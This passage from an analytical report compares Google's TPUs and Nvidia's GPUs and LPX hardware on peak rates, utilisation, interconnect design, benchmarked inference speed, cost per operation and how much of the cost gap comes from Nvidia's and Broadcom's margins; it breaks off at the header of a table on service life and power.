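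| | LPU | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate, 8-bit floating point (trillion operations/s) | 1,200 | 17,500 |
| Main memory for weights | 0.5 GB on the chip | 288 GB of HBM |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 150 | 19–22 |

*Nvidia Inference* (2026) gives the LPU's peak rate, and its memory figures come from NVIDIA. The LPU needs 8 operations per byte to reach its peak under the roofline formula, while Rubin needs 800 to 900. A model with 8-bit weights and a batch size of one performs about 2 operations per byte. At that ratio, the LPU could run at up to 300 trillion operations a second and Rubin at about 40 trillion, even though Rubin's peak is almost 15 times as high.

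The LPU's weakness is its small memory capacity. A model with 2 trillion 8-bit weights would fit in the memory of seven Rubin GPUs but would fill 4,000 LPUs, or almost 16 racks. Nvidia therefore pairs the two chips. In one arrangement, GPUs process the user's prompt and LPUs write the answer. In another, GPUs handle attention and store the KV cache, while LPUs compute the fully connected layers. In a third, LPUs run a small model that drafts the answer, and GPUs run a larger model that checks it.

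The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured LPX at 3,431 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, after a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Nvidia says this is four times the speed of the nearest alternative. StorageReview points out that Nvidia ran the test on a private system before release, while the competing results came from services open to customers. The test also measures how quickly one user gets an answer, not how many users a rack can serve or at what cost.

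In September 2025, before it praised the versatility of its GPUs, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a specialised accelerator with cheaper memory for processing long prompts. 3DTested says LPX appears to have replaced it. Nvidia still describes its Rubin racks as "the flexible, general-purpose" part of the system, which is consistent with the claim of versatility. But LPX is hard to reconcile with a general claim that GPUs outperform ASICs, because it is a specialised chip that Nvidia now sells to users who want answers as fast as possible. Jon Peddie Research sees this as a move towards different processors for different parts of the workload, but notes that the economics and utilisation of LPX at production scale are still open questions.

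## How much work do current TPUs and GPUs deliver?

Google's Ironwood and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU, have almost equal peak rates. In tests that SemiAnalysis published in September 2026, one Ironwood chip processed between about 0.76 and 1.05 times as much text per second as one B200, depending on how fast each user needed an answer. Nvidia's newer Rubin has almost four times the peak rate of either chip. Google's eighth-generation TPUs narrow that gap, but none of them was generally available in mid-November 2026.

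### Specifications

The table gives peak rates without sparsity, and "about" marks an estimate. The last column shows how things stood in November 2026.

| Chip | 8-bit peak (trillion operations/s) | 4-bit peak (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 4,600 | No 4-bit hardware | 192 | 7.4 | Generally available |
| TPU 8t | about 6,300 | 12,600 | 216 | 6.5 | Announced April 2026 |
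| TPU 8i | about 5,050 | 10,100 | 288 | 8.6 | Announced April 2026 |
| TPU 8i Max | about 10,100 | about 20,200 | 384 (uncertain) | 17.2 | Announced November 2026 |
| TPU 8tx | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Announced November 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | about 9,000 | 192 | about 8 | Shipping |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 19–22 | Working systems by August 2026 |

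The figures for Ironwood, and the B200's 8-bit rate and memory size, come from The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*. Gupta and Mugazambi publish only 4-bit rates for TPU 8t and 8i. They say 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of TPU 8t's matrix units, so the table's 8-bit estimates for both chips are half their 4-bit rates. TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as TPU 8t.

The memory size of TPU 8i Max is uncertain. *What’s new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026), a recap of Google Cloud's announcements, gives 384 gigabytes, which is less than the 576 gigabytes in two TPU 8i chips. The figure could be right, because Google Cloud promises twice the arithmetic, on-chip memory and bandwidth of TPU 8i but doesn't mention main memory capacity. It could also be a mix-up with the 384 megabytes of on-chip memory in a TPU 8i.

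The table omits power because Gupta and Mugazambi give no wattage for the new TPUs. They claim only that the chips deliver up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt.

"Chip" is also an inconsistent unit. Ironwood has two compute dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, and software treats them as two devices. TPU 8i Max doubles the figures for TPU 8i by putting two of those chips in a package, so the increase is not evidence of better silicon.

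### Why peak rates mislead

A peak rate is the result of a multiplication, not a measurement:

**peak rate = operations per unit per clock cycle × number of units × clock speed**

The first TPU's peak speed was 2 × 65,536 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion operations a second. A manufacturer can choose how to count each of the three factors in a way that makes its chip look faster.

Clock speed is the biggest obstacle to GPUs reaching their peak performance. Nvidia's and AMD's chips adjust their clocks continually to stay within power and temperature limits. According to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), both companies calculate the peak from a chip's highest clock speed, even if the chip reaches it only intermittently. In tests with matrix shapes chosen for the highest speed, Nvidia's Hopper generation reached about 80% of its peak, Blackwell somewhere in the 70s and AMD's MI300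 series between 50% and 70%. At 75%, a B200 would deliver about 3,400 trillion 8-bit operations a second instead of its peak of 4,500 trillion.

Some tests also fill the matrices with zeros. A transistor uses most of its energy when it switches between 0 and 1, and repeatedly multiplying zeros causes very little switching. The chip therefore draws less power and can run at a higher clock speed than it could with a real model's numbers.

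Speeds quoted with sparsity are inflated because they count skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. The H100's 8-bit peak is about 2,000 trillion operations a second without sparsity and 4,000 trillion with it. Tom's Hardware lists TPU 8i Max at about 20,200 trillion 4-bit operations a second and Nvidia's Rubin at 50,000 trillion for inference. Nvidia's figure for Rubin without sparsity is 35,000 trillion, which would put the TPU at 58% of Rubin's rate instead of 40%.

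Google's comparisons sometimes mix number formats. Google Cloud says a pod of TPU 8t chips has nearly three times the computing performance of a pod of the previous generation, Ironwood. An Ironwood pod peaks at 42.5 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) in 8-bit arithmetic. The new pod's 9,600 chips reach 121 exaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, or 2.8 times as much. In 8-bit arithmetic they would reach about 60 exaflops, or 1.4 times as much. The Next Web repeats another of Google's comparisons, that an Ironwood pod has more than 24 times the capacity of El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer at the time. But El Capitan's rating is for 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more demanding.

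Patel and colleagues argue that Google's peak rates are nevertheless more realistic than Nvidia's. Google used most of its TPUs itself, so it had little reason to exaggerate, and it accepted lower speeds in return for fewer hardware failures. This argument rests on incentives rather than measurements of Ironwood, and it is weaker now that Google sells TPUs to other companies.

### Utilisation

Real programs fall well below even a realistic peak, because chips wait for memory, for other chips and for steps that don't use the matrix units. Utilisation measures the shortfall:

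**utilisation = model operations completed per second ÷ peak operations per second**

Only the operations that the model requires count. A matrix unit that is busy multiplying padding adds nothing to the figure.

Suppose 1,000 Ironwood chips are training a model with 100 billion weights in 8-bit arithmetic and process 3 million tokens a second. Each token takes about two operations per weight, tripled for training, which comes to 6 × 100 billion = 600 billion operations. The chips therefore deliver 1.8 exaflops. Their combined peak is 4.6 exaflops, so utilisation is 39%.

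Patel and colleagues give 30% utilisation as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia's GPUs. They believe that Anthropic, which has engineers experienced with TPUs, can reach 40% on Ironwood. At those rates, an Ironwood would deliver 1,840 trillion operations a second, 36% more than a B200's 1,350 trillion. If both ran at 30%, the lead would be only 2%. Nearly all of the advantage comes from the assumed difference in utilisation, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

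Part of the assumed gap may also come from the way companies calculate peaks. If a Blackwell GPU can sustain only 75% of its rated speed, then 30% of the rated speed is 40% of what the chip can do. A TPU that can sustain its full rated speed would show higher utilisation even if its programmers kept it no busier. It is therefore safer to compare how much work two chips complete than to compare their utilisation.

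Inference is often limited by something other than arithmetic. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares chips on memory, communication between chips, and operations per second.

### Two ways to connect chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so their speed depends on how quickly chips can exchange data. Google and Nvidia solve this problem in different ways.

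Each Ironwood chip has direct links to six others, one in each direction along three axes. The basic block is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, which fills one rack. Copper connects neighbours inside the cube. Sixteen optical fibre links run from each of the cube's six faces to optical circuit switches. The switches connect each link either to the opposite face of the same cube or to another cube, so that every line of chips closes into a ring. A three-dimensional grid of such rings is called a torus.

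An optical circuit switch works like an old telephone exchange. Mirrors direct the light from one fibre into another, and the connection stays in place until software moves the mirrors. The switch saves time and power because it doesn't convert light into electrical signals or read addresses. Each of the 16 positions on a cube's face needs its own switch for each of the three axes, so a full pod needs 48 switches. Each switch has 144 inputs and 144 outputs, enough for 144 cubes, or 9,216 chips.

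This arrangement also lets Google work around failures. Any cube can connect to any other in the building, so software can replace a faulty one within seconds. But very large groups of chips are still hard to keep running. If each rack worked 99.9% of the time, all 144 would work at once only 87% of the time. Patel and colleagues report that in late 2025 Google offered groups of 4 to 2,048 Ironwood chips, although the hardware could support 9,216.

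Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs through electronic switches. These read the address on each packet of data and forward it, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. But a program that needs more than 72 GPUs has to send some of its data over a slower network between racks.

The torus suits the all-reduce traffic of training because chips can pass weight updates around a ring, and each transfer uses only one link. It is also cheaper than most switched networks because it needs fewer switches.

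Mixture-of-experts models produce traffic that suits a torus much less well, because in every expert layer each token must be sent to experts that can be on any chip, and the results must be sent back. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, a message between two randomly chosen chips crosses 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 links on average and uses capacity on each one. The links can therefore deliver at most about an eighth as much of this traffic as they can between neighbours.

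Delays matter as much as capacity because they occur in every layer. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that Google's engineers saved about 80 microseconds per layer on DeepSeek-V3 by merging two small transfers into one. The saving applies to 58 layers, so it totals about 4.6 milliseconds for each pass through the network. For comparison, a user who receives 100 tokens a second, one per pass, gets a new token every 10 milliseconds.

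Gupta and Mugazambi describe TPU 8i's Boardfly network as a hierarchy that cuts the longest route between chips from 16 steps to seven. Four chips share a board, copper cables connect each board directly to the other seven in its group, and optical switches connect 36 groups. That makes 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. On the longest route, a message could, for example, cross its own board, move to another board in the group, cross that one, take an optical link to the destination group, and repeat the first three steps there.

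Google claims that Boardfly cuts delays by up to 50% in communication-heavy work. The network is much smaller than TPU 8t's 9,600-chip torus, but size matters less for inference because serving a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

The number of steps is only a rough guide to delay, because a step through a switch can take longer than one between neighbouring chips. Ibarra and colleagues say that, when mixture-of-experts messages are small, their forthcoming measurements show lower delays in many cases on the TPU torus than on Nvidia's single-switch network. If these results are confirmed, the torus slows these models less than the difference between 16 steps and one would imply.

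### Measured inference speed

SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, InferenceX, measures how many tokens a chip can process while serving users at a given speed. Its September 2026 results for Ironwood were the first from outside Google. The tests ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, in 8-bit arithmetic, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Google's main setup for the model divides the work among four Ironwood chips, each of which counts as two devices. The competing GPUs were the B200 and the B300, a later Blackwell chip with 288 gigabytes of memory.

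At 20 tokens a second for each user, Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens a second per chip, counting both prompts and answers. The B200 processed 8,903 and the B300 8,925. Ibarra and colleagues report the other results mainly as cost per token. Each chip's hourly cost stays the same across the results, so the ratios in speed can be calculated from the ratios in cost.

| Requirement | Ironwood relative to B200 | Ironwood relative to B300 |
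|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second for each user | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 100 tokens per second for each user | about 0.86 | about 0.82 |
| Median response complete in 20 seconds | about 0.76 | about 0.72 |

Ironwood was thus slightly ahead when users could wait, but clearly behind when they needed fast responses. Even at Ironwood's best setting, users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. Ironwood was still cheaper per token in most of the comparisons because its hourly cost, as estimated by SemiAnalysis, is much lower.

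The choice of 8-bit arithmetic favoured Ironwood. Blackwell can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which doubles its peak rate and halves the data it reads for each weight. Nvidia's chips kept the lead in that format, though the answers lost some quality.

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, also did better with disaggregated serving, which uses one group of chips to process prompts and another to generate answers. This stops long prompts from delaying other users' answers. Google had used the technique internally for years but had not finished the version for customers. Without it, Ironwood delivered about as much work per dollar as the GB300 at short and long response times, and the GB300 delivered about 30% more at response times in between.

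Software made a large difference to all of these results. Google's engineers found that half of the space set aside for the KV cache held padding. Rearranging the data doubled the usable space, raised throughput by 16.5% with 128 simultaneous requests and cut the median wait for the first token by 95%. In another case, they overlapped communication between chips with other work and gained between 4% and 14%. The September figures therefore describe the chip running particular software at an early stage of tuning.

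### Tests with AI agents

Two months later SemiAnalysis tested Ironwood on AgentX, a benchmark based on AI agents that write software. An agent repeatedly sends the model a growing history of its work. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, describe conversations of up to a million tokens, in which the system can reuse more than 95% of its earlier results from the KV cache. The benchmark therefore depends more on memory and less on arithmetic than the September test did.

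Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, report the results in tokens per dollar. AMD's MI355X is a competing GPU.

| Model and format | Ironwood's tokens per dollar |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, 8-bit | 1.2 to 2.7 times those of the B200, B300 and MI355X |
| Qwen3.5, 8-bit | More than GB300 at 8 bits, about equal to GB300 at 4 bits |
| Kimi K3, 4-bit weights | 1.15 to 2.5 times those of the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X; close to GB300 |
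| Muse Spark Open, 4-bit weights | Close to Nvidia's chips |

These ratios overstate how much work Ironwood does, because they include its lower cost. On the September estimates, an hour on a B200 costs about 1.4 times as much as an hour on an Ironwood. Ironwood would therefore be about 16% slower than a B200 if it produced 1.2 times as many tokens per dollar, and almost twice as fast if it produced 2.7 times as many.

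The Qwen3.5 result shows how quickly the ranking can change. With disaggregated serving, Ironwood beat the GB300 in 8-bit arithmetic at every speed. In response, Nvidia assigned engineers to improve its 4-bit result. Shan and colleagues report that Ironwood still delivered 1.64 times as much per dollar as Nvidia's first attempt across most of the range, but they expect that Nvidia could regain a slight lead in that format with more tuning.

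SemiAnalysis's tests are not fully independent of chipmakers, although it makes no chips itself. Google's engineers did much of the tuning for the September results. Two makers of serving software, RadixArk and Inferact, submitted the results for Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3, and both work with Google on TPU support. Their involvement is reasonable in a test of what a chip can do with expert help, but a customer who runs an unusual model without that help should expect lower performance.

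### Training benchmarks

MLPerf, the benchmark that Google used to compare its fourth-generation TPU with the A100, covers training as well. An industry group sets the rules, and the companies run the tests themselves. The training test measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of quality.

Google (2026) published ten results in the November 2026 round, some on Ironwood and some on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which Google also rents out. Because one company ran both kinds of chip, the results avoid some of the differences between rival teams, although Google has more experience with its own chips. Companies choose how many chips to enter, so the fastest system doesn't necessarily have the better chip. For example, a system that takes 15 minutes with 500 chips uses 7,500 chip-minutes, so each chip does more work per minute than in a system that takes 10 minutes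 with 1,000 chips and uses 10,000. Chip-minutes are comparable only for the same model, and the comparison favours smaller systems, which lose less time to communication.

### What Google and Nvidia claim for their newest chips

Google says that TPU 8t delivers up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar as Ironwood. Gupta and Mugazambi don't name the model or the number format behind this figure. TPU 8t's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic is also 2.7 times Ironwood's peak in 8-bit arithmetic, so the claim may depend on customers being able to train in 4-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, TPU 8t's peak is only about 1.4 times Ironwood's, and its memory bandwidth is 11% lower.

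Google claims that TPU 8i delivers up to 80% more inference per dollar, particularly for large mixture-of-experts models that have to answer quickly. Memory bandwidth rose by only 17%, so most of the gain would have to come from 4-bit weights, the larger on-chip memory, the Boardfly network or a lower price. All four are plausible, and the first two should help most when the chip would otherwise be waiting for data.

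Google also advertises a network that can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips and deliver more than 1,700 exaflops "with near-linear scaling performance". Multiplying 134,000 by each chip's 4-bit peak gives 1,688 exaflops, so the advertised figure is a total of peak rates, not a measurement of a training run.

Nvidia's claims for Rubin are larger. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs handled up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack on recorded sessions of coding agents. Nvidia ran this test on working hardware. NVIDIA (2026) also claims that Rubin led the November 2026 MLPerf Endpoints results for serving agents.

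The chip's specifications can't explain a gain of 30 times. Rubin has about four times the B200's peak rate in either format and less than three times its memory bandwidth, before adjusting for power. The claim is for "up to" 30 times, and the choice of response speed probably accounts for much of the rest. An older system has to serve fewer users at once to give each of them faster answers, and near its top speed it can serve hardly any. If a newer system can still serve many users at that speed, the ratio between the two can be almost any size. The gain is much smaller for users who accept slower answers.

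## What does a unit of computation cost on each, and who earns the margin?

SemiAnalysis estimates that a large customer pays about 20% to 50% less for the same amount of useful arithmetic on Ironwood than on Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Much of that difference probably comes from Nvidia's profit margin rather than from cheaper hardware, so Nvidia could remove a good part of it by cutting its prices.

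### Cost per useful operation

A chip with a low hourly cost can still be expensive if it spends most of its time waiting for data. The comparison therefore has to include utilisation:

**cost per useful operation = hourly cost of ownership ÷ (peak rate × utilisation)**

For a company that rents its chips, the rent takes the place of the cost of ownership.

Patel and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that Anthropic rents Ironwood from Google for about $1.60 per chip-hour. They put that about 41% below the cost of a GB300, which implies about $2.71 per GPU-hour. At 40% utilisation, an Ironwood performs 6.6 billion billion useful 8-bit operations an hour, so a billion billion cost 24 cents. The estimates imply that a GB300's peak rate is about 7% higher, but at 30% utilisation it performs 5.3 billion billion operations an hour, so a billion billion cost 51 cents. SemiAnalysis's headline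 saving of 52% comes from this difference.

On the same figures, a TPU at about 19% utilisation matches the cost per unit of computation of a GPU at 30%. The TPU's rent is 59% of the GPU's cost and its peak throughput is 7% lower, so the break-even utilisation is 30% × 0.59 × 1.07. Google pays less than Anthropic, so its break-even point is about 15%. The table compares Ironwood at several levels of utilisation with a GB300 at 30%.

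| Ironwood's utilisation | Cost per operation when rented by Anthropic | Cost per operation for Google |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 27% higher | Equal |
| 19% | Equal | 21% lower |
| 30% | 37% lower | 50% lower |
| 40% | 52% lower | 62% lower |

The increase from 37% to 52% depends entirely on the assumption that Anthropic's engineers get more out of a TPU than the typical customer gets out of a GPU.

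The comparison also depends on the GPU chosen. A GB300 costs more than the older GB200 partly because it has 288 gigabytes of memory per GPU instead of 192, which a calculation based only on arithmetic ignores. Patel and colleagues estimate that a rented Ironwood costs up to 30% less per hour than a GB200, with about 10% less peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth. At equal utilisation, that makes it up to about 22% cheaper per operation and per byte read from memory. Ironwood's advantage over the GB300 in cost per gigabyte of memory capacity is smaller, at about 0.83 cents an hour against 0.94, or 11% less.

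Google's own cost for its chip is roughly $1.28 an hour, about 44% below that of a GB200. By September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues were using $1.03 for Google's chip. Either Google's costs fell by a fifth in ten months or the earlier estimate was too high, and in both cases the figures are not reliable to the cent.

These are estimates by a firm that sells research, not prices from contracts. SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model* is a commercial product for investors and for companies that buy computing power, which gives the firm a reason to be accurate but also to publish striking numbers. Its figures also can't always be used to check one another. Patel and colleagues value Anthropic's rental of 600,000 Ironwoods at $42 billion, but this equals the hourly rate of $1.60 per chip over five years, so the two figures are probably the same estimate.

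### The cost of inference

SemiAnalysis's September tests use measured speed instead of the assumed utilisation, but the hourly costs are still estimates. The table gives the cost per million tokens, including both prompts and answers, for a large laboratory that buys its chips. The first row is calculated from the measured speeds and the published ratios.

| Requirement | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
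|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second for each user | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Median response complete in 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

Ironwood was 8% to 34% cheaper than the B200 and 25% to 49% cheaper than the B300. At a median response time of about 30 seconds, however, the B200 was the cheaper chip. The results fit the more modest of the November 2025 estimates reasonably well.

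The ranking also depends on whose costs one uses. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* distinguishes what a chip costs its designer to run from what a customer pays for it. In the first row of the table, Ironwood produces 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 at the customer's cost and 77% more at Google's. The 50% figure is the relevant one for a company choosing a chip, while the 77% figure helps explain how cheaply Google can run its own models.

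Software can affect the cost per token far more than the price difference between a TPU and a GPU does. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis showed the same B300 running DeepSeek R1 at about 1,000, 8,000 or 14,000 tokens a second, depending on the serving techniques used. The GPU's hourly cost doesn't change, so each token costs about 14 times as much at the slowest speed as at the fastest.

### Other estimates and rental prices

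Estimates from outside SemiAnalysis vary widely. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) had to infer the cost of earlier TPUs because Google had never sold any. It took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of an estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a GPU with equivalent performance, which came to about $5,000 for each version. The equivalent GPUs cost between about $9,800 and $12,100, so the estimates of manufacturing cost must have been only a little over $2,000. The GPU price is about five times the estimated TPU manufacturing cost, and most of that gap is margin.

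*Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) used Google's on-demand prices instead. Fine-tuning a model with 31 billion weights cost $56 on TPUs and $119 on two H100 GPUs. Serving it cost about $22 an hour on both. One training run plus 24 hours of serving therefore cost $573 on the TPUs and $650 on the GPUs, a saving of 12%. The study reports that the TPU is 1.82 times cheaper for this workload, but its table gives that ratio for the training run plus only one hour of serving. The TPUs did better with long inputs, where each output token cost 41% less.

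In late 2025, however, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis found that Trillium delivered only a fifth as much per dollar as Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues object that the serving software was only a few months old and that no major customer pays the list price of $2.70 an hour. Discounts alone can't explain the whole gap, because the price would have to fall to $0.54 an hour to close it. If the benchmark understated what a TPU can do, software must account for much of the error. The result may still have been right about what an ordinary customer would have got at the time.

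The next table shows why comparisons of rental prices can support almost any conclusion.

| Chip | Dollars per chip-hour | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 1.03 | Estimated cost to Google, September 2026 |
| Ironwood | about 1.21 | Estimated cost to a large buyer, September 2026 |
| Ironwood | 1.60 | Estimated rent for Anthropic, November 2025 |
| Trillium | 2.70 | Google's list price, November 2025 |
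| TPU v5e | 1.20 | Google's list price, November 2026 |
| GB200 | about 2.29 | Estimated cost of ownership, November 2025 |
| GB300 | about 2.71 | Estimated cost of ownership, November 2025 |
| GB200 | 8.00 | List price of a smaller cloud, 2026 |
| H100 | 11.06 | Google's on-demand price, May 2026 |

The v5e price comes from *Using the Whole Slice* (2026), a study of protein-structure prediction on TPUs, and the $8.00 price comes from the provider GMI Cloud. On these figures, Google charges an occasional customer more for a Trillium than it charges Anthropic for a much faster Ironwood. The list price of a GB200 is about three and a half times its estimated cost of ownership. Small customers therefore face different prices from those SemiAnalysis describes. A more useful comparison for them is the cost of running their own model on each chip at the prices they can get.

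### Who gets the money

Google and Nvidia both pay outside suppliers for manufacturing and memory, so those suppliers' profits add to the cost of both TPUs and GPUs. *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* (Patel, Cozma and Wong, 2023) names the Taiwanese company TSMC as the manufacturer of every TPU up to that point, and Samsung and SK Hynix as the suppliers of their high-bandwidth memory.

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which helps design them and earns a high margin on the chips. Google adds its own margin when it rents them out. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* reports that Google planned two versions of its eighth-generation TPU, one with Broadcom and one with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. A second partner should give Google more bargaining power over Broadcom's margin.

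Nvidia designs its own GPUs, so it doesn't share its margin with a partner like Broadcom. It also earns that margin on the other parts of the system it sells, which Patel and colleagues list as processors, switches, network cards, memory, cables and connectors.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8%, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, so on average it sold its goods for about four times what they cost. Nvidia has to pay its chip designers and programmers out of that margin, so its profit is smaller. Google pays for the same kind of work, and a fair comparison would include design costs for both companies.

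SemiAnalysis estimates that in the first phase of Anthropic's deal, Broadcom sells it 400,000 Ironwood TPUs in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 a chip. Over five years of continuous use, that comes to about $0.57 an hour, slightly less than half of the $1.21 that SemiAnalysis estimates as a large buyer's total hourly cost per chip. The other $0.64 has to cover electricity, cooling, buildings and other costs. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) gives a similar proportion for accelerators in general, with networking, cooling and power equipment often costing as much as the chips, and sometimes more. If that equipment costs the same as the chips, halving the chip price cuts the total by only a quarter.

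On the rented chips, Google keeps about 20% of Anthropic's $1.60 if its own cost is $1.28, and about 36% if its cost is $1.03. Patel and colleagues calculate that this is a higher operating margin than cloud companies earn on other large GPU deals, and that only Oracle's contract with OpenAI comes close. *Google Cloud CEO* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Thomas Kurian as saying that Google earns back its spending on AI servers in under two years, and that its own chips take half as long as GPUs. The faster payback doesn't show that TPUs are more efficient, because Google pays Nvidia's margin on every GPU it rents out and would earn back its spending on its own chips sooner even if they cost the same to make.

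Memory suppliers may now receive the largest share of spending on AI server hardware. Hart (2026), in *Google's TPUs and Software Tackle 75% AI Memory Costs*, reports that a Google Cloud supply-chain director put high-performance memory at more than 75% of the hardware cost of an AI server. That would leave less than a quarter for everything else, including the processor with its matrix units. The figure seems inconsistent with Patel and colleagues' view ten months earlier that the silicon was the largest item, unless memory prices had risen sharply or their figure counted the memory inside the chip package. If it is even roughly right, a more efficient matrix unit can save only a small part of the server's price, and its main financial benefits must come from using less power and finishing more work with the same memory.

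### How much would survive a cut in Nvidia's prices?

Whether Google's or Nvidia's network switches are cheaper depends on whether Nvidia's margin is counted. According to Patel, Cozma and Wong, connecting 4,096 fourth-generation TPUs took 48 of Google's optical switches, while the same number of Nvidia GPUs needed about 568 InfiniBand switches. Each optical switch cost Google 3.2 to 3.5 times as much as an InfiniBand switch cost Nvidia's customers, so Google's switches were about 70% cheaper overall. Without Nvidia's margin, each optical switch cost 12.8 to 14 times as much as an InfiniBand switch, which made Google's switches 8% to 18% more expensive overall. Including the optical transceivers that Nvidia's network also needed made the two totals about equal or Google's lower.

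The same test applies to whole systems, but the result depends on what share of a GB300's hourly cost goes to Nvidia hardware. SemiAnalysis sells that breakdown to subscribers, so the next table uses three assumed shares. It shows how far Nvidia would have to cut its prices to match the rented Ironwood's cost per operation, with both at 30% utilisation, and how much of a 75% gross margin would remain.

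| Nvidia hardware as share of hourly cost | Price cut needed | Nvidia's gross margin after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 73% | 6% |
| Two-thirds | 55% | 44% |
| Four-fifths | 46% | 54% |

The lower two rows are more plausible. If a GB300 had the same $0.64 of other costs as an Ironwood, hardware would make up about three-quarters of its $2.71, though its power and cooling may cost more. Nvidia could then match Google's price and keep a margin of around 50%. That would be high for most manufacturers, but Nvidia's shareholders would lose heavily.

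The middle row also suggests that the technical saving is roughly zero. If Nvidia sold its hardware for what it costs to make, a GB300 would cost about $1.36 an hour instead of $2.71. Because the GB300 has a slightly higher peak, that is about the same per operation as the $1.28 Google was paying for an Ironwood. On these assumptions, Nvidia's margin explains the whole difference at equal utilisation.

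But Google's $1.28 still includes Broadcom's margin. If half of the $1.28 went to Broadcom, and half of Broadcom's share was gross profit, an Ironwood would cost $0.96 without that profit, about 25% less per operation than the GPU. The TPU may therefore be cheaper to build and run, but outsiders can't say by how much without knowing what Broadcom charges.

Google could also respond to a price cut by lowering its own prices. In September 2026 its own cost was about $0.18 an hour below a large buyer's, and further below Anthropic's rent. Google can afford to earn little on TPUs for a while if that brings in customers.

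Nvidia can also compete by selling a faster chip at a similar margin. In July 2026 Ibarra and colleagues measured five times as much work per dollar on early Rubin systems as on the GB200, using DeepSeek R1. In the September tests, Ironwood's best result was 1.5 times the B200's work per dollar, and Google says TPU 8i delivers up to 1.8 times as much as Ironwood. Multiplying these best cases would put TPU 8i at 2.7 times the B200. The figures come from different tests and can't be combined with confidence, but they suggest that TPU 8i could lose the cost advantage that Ironwood had. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis saw this risk in 2025 and thought a later Rubin rack might even be cheaper than the eighth-generation TPU for Google's own work.

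### TPUs as a bargaining tool

Patel and colleagues claim that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet before it used a single TPU, because it could credibly threaten to buy them. They count Nvidia's investment as if it were a reduction in the cost of the GPUs. They write that Nvidia prefers to invest in its largest customers instead of cutting prices, because lower prices would reduce its gross margin and alarm investors. The Decoder describes the saving as a discount that OpenAI negotiated, which differs from the original argument.

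Whether that is right depends on the value of the shares. Suppose a laboratory buys $10 billion of GPUs and Nvidia buys $3 billion of the laboratory's shares, which reduces the laboratory's net outlay by 30%. If the shares are worth $3 billion, the laboratory has paid full price for the GPUs and raised money by selling shares at their fair value. If they are worth only $2.5 billion, the real discount is $500 million, or 5%. Easier access to capital is also worth something to a company that loses money, but the full 30% is a saving only if the shares are worth nothing.

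The TPU's role in Nvidia's decision to invest is also uncertain. Nvidia had other reasons, such as helping a major customer pay for more GPUs, and no one can observe what it would have done without competition from Google.

Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this reading but can't confirm it. If Nvidia had cut all its prices by 30%, its gross margin would have fallen from 75% to about 64%, but a year later it was still 74.8%. A 30% discount for one customer that accounts for a tenth of sales would have lowered the margin by less than one percentage point, too little to notice. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) records a gross margin forecast of 71–72% for the following quarter. A price cut of about 12% would alone explain that fall, but so would a 13% rise in the cost of components.

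The threat to buy TPUs has since become more credible. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that OpenAI announced a plan in October 2026 to buy them, and that Anthropic's share prospectus tied roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to them. Large buyers can plausibly get better terms from Nvidia because they could buy TPUs instead. How much better is unknown, and a customer buying a few dozen GPUs has no such leverage.

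### Service life, power and idle time

A chip's estimated hourly cost depends on assumptions about how long it lasts, what its electricity costs and how much of the time it is in use. The next table varies these assumptions for two invented chips of equal speed. Chip A costs $25,000 and chip B $60,000. Each has other costs of $0.65 an hour, including $0.12 for 1.5 kilowatts of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

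| Case | Chip A (dollars per hour) | Chip B (dollars per hour) | Saving with A |
|---|---|---|---|
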